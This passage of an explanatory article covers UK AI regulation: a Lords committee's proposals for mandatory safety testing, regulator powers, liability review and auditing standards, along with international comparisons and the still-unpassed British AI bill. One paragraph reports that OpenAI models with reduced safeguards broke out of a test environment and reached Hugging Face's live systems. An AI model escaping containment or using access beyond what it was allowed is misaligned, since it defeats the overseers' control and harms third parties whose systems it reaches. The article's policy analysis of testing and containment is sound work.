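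The lobbying contest that had worried the committee later took place. In July 2026 Microsoft, NVIDIA, Meta and others published a joint defence of open models, while OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Woodward and Rogoyski, were making the opposite case in Washington.

### From safety tests to a British AI law

The committee did not want a large new law aimed only at LLMs, because the technology was too new and the risk of stifling innovation too great. Its main proposals were narrower:

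- mandatory safety tests for high-risk, high-impact models, since relying on the voluntary promises of a few firms would be "naïve";
- powers for some regulators to investigate companies and impose sanctions;
- a legal review of liability, meaning who is responsible when an AI system causes harm;
- accredited standards and common auditing methods, which the committee called the immediate priority.

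These proposals depend on one another. An auditor needs an agreed standard to check against, and a regulator that finds a failure needs the power to act on it. McLean warned that the science was also missing, because AI did not yet have tests equivalent to even the first stage of a drug trial.

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing several models with reduced safeguards in what it thought was an isolated environment when they broke out and reached the live systems of another company, Hugging Face. Woodward and Rogoyski reject the common claim that the models had "gone rogue" and blame the people who set up the test. They argue that regulators concentrate too much on the terms of a model's public release and too little on how companies deploy and contain it. A mandatory test before release would not have prevented this accident, which happened during a test, so the committee's proposal would also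 need rules for testing in the laboratory.

The committee thought the UK should not copy any foreign approach to regulation. It admired the EU's attention to serious risks, America's preference for sector-specific rules, and China's speed in addressing its own concerns. But the UK has neither the EU's large market nor America's dominant companies. The Glenlead Centre warned that a country without its own law would become a "rule-taker", because businesses would comply with stricter rules made elsewhere. Anu Bradford of Columbia Law School wanted legislators to start early and give developers no "free pass". Rogoyski's 2026 paper mentions the EU's AI Act favourably, as an early example of a law that names unacceptable uses, but does not compare it with British policy.

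Camrose had told the committee that he had no "philosophical objection" to legislation and expected "binding requirements" eventually. Labour went further in the Lords debate of 21 November 2024, when its minister promised a law for the few developers of "the most far-reaching AI models". The law would focus on future systems and leave individual sectors to their existing regulators. The minister said this was closer to the American approach than to the European one. It was also close to the committee's idea of compulsory tests for the riskiest models. Since the UK has no frontier laboratory of its own, such a law would mostly bind companies based in the US.

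Two years later the promised law had still not been passed. In a statement on 30 November 2026 the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and he indicated that international principles should come before a British AI bill. In 2024, by contrast, the committee had supported international cooperation but expected it to be slow, and said that it "must not delay domestic action".
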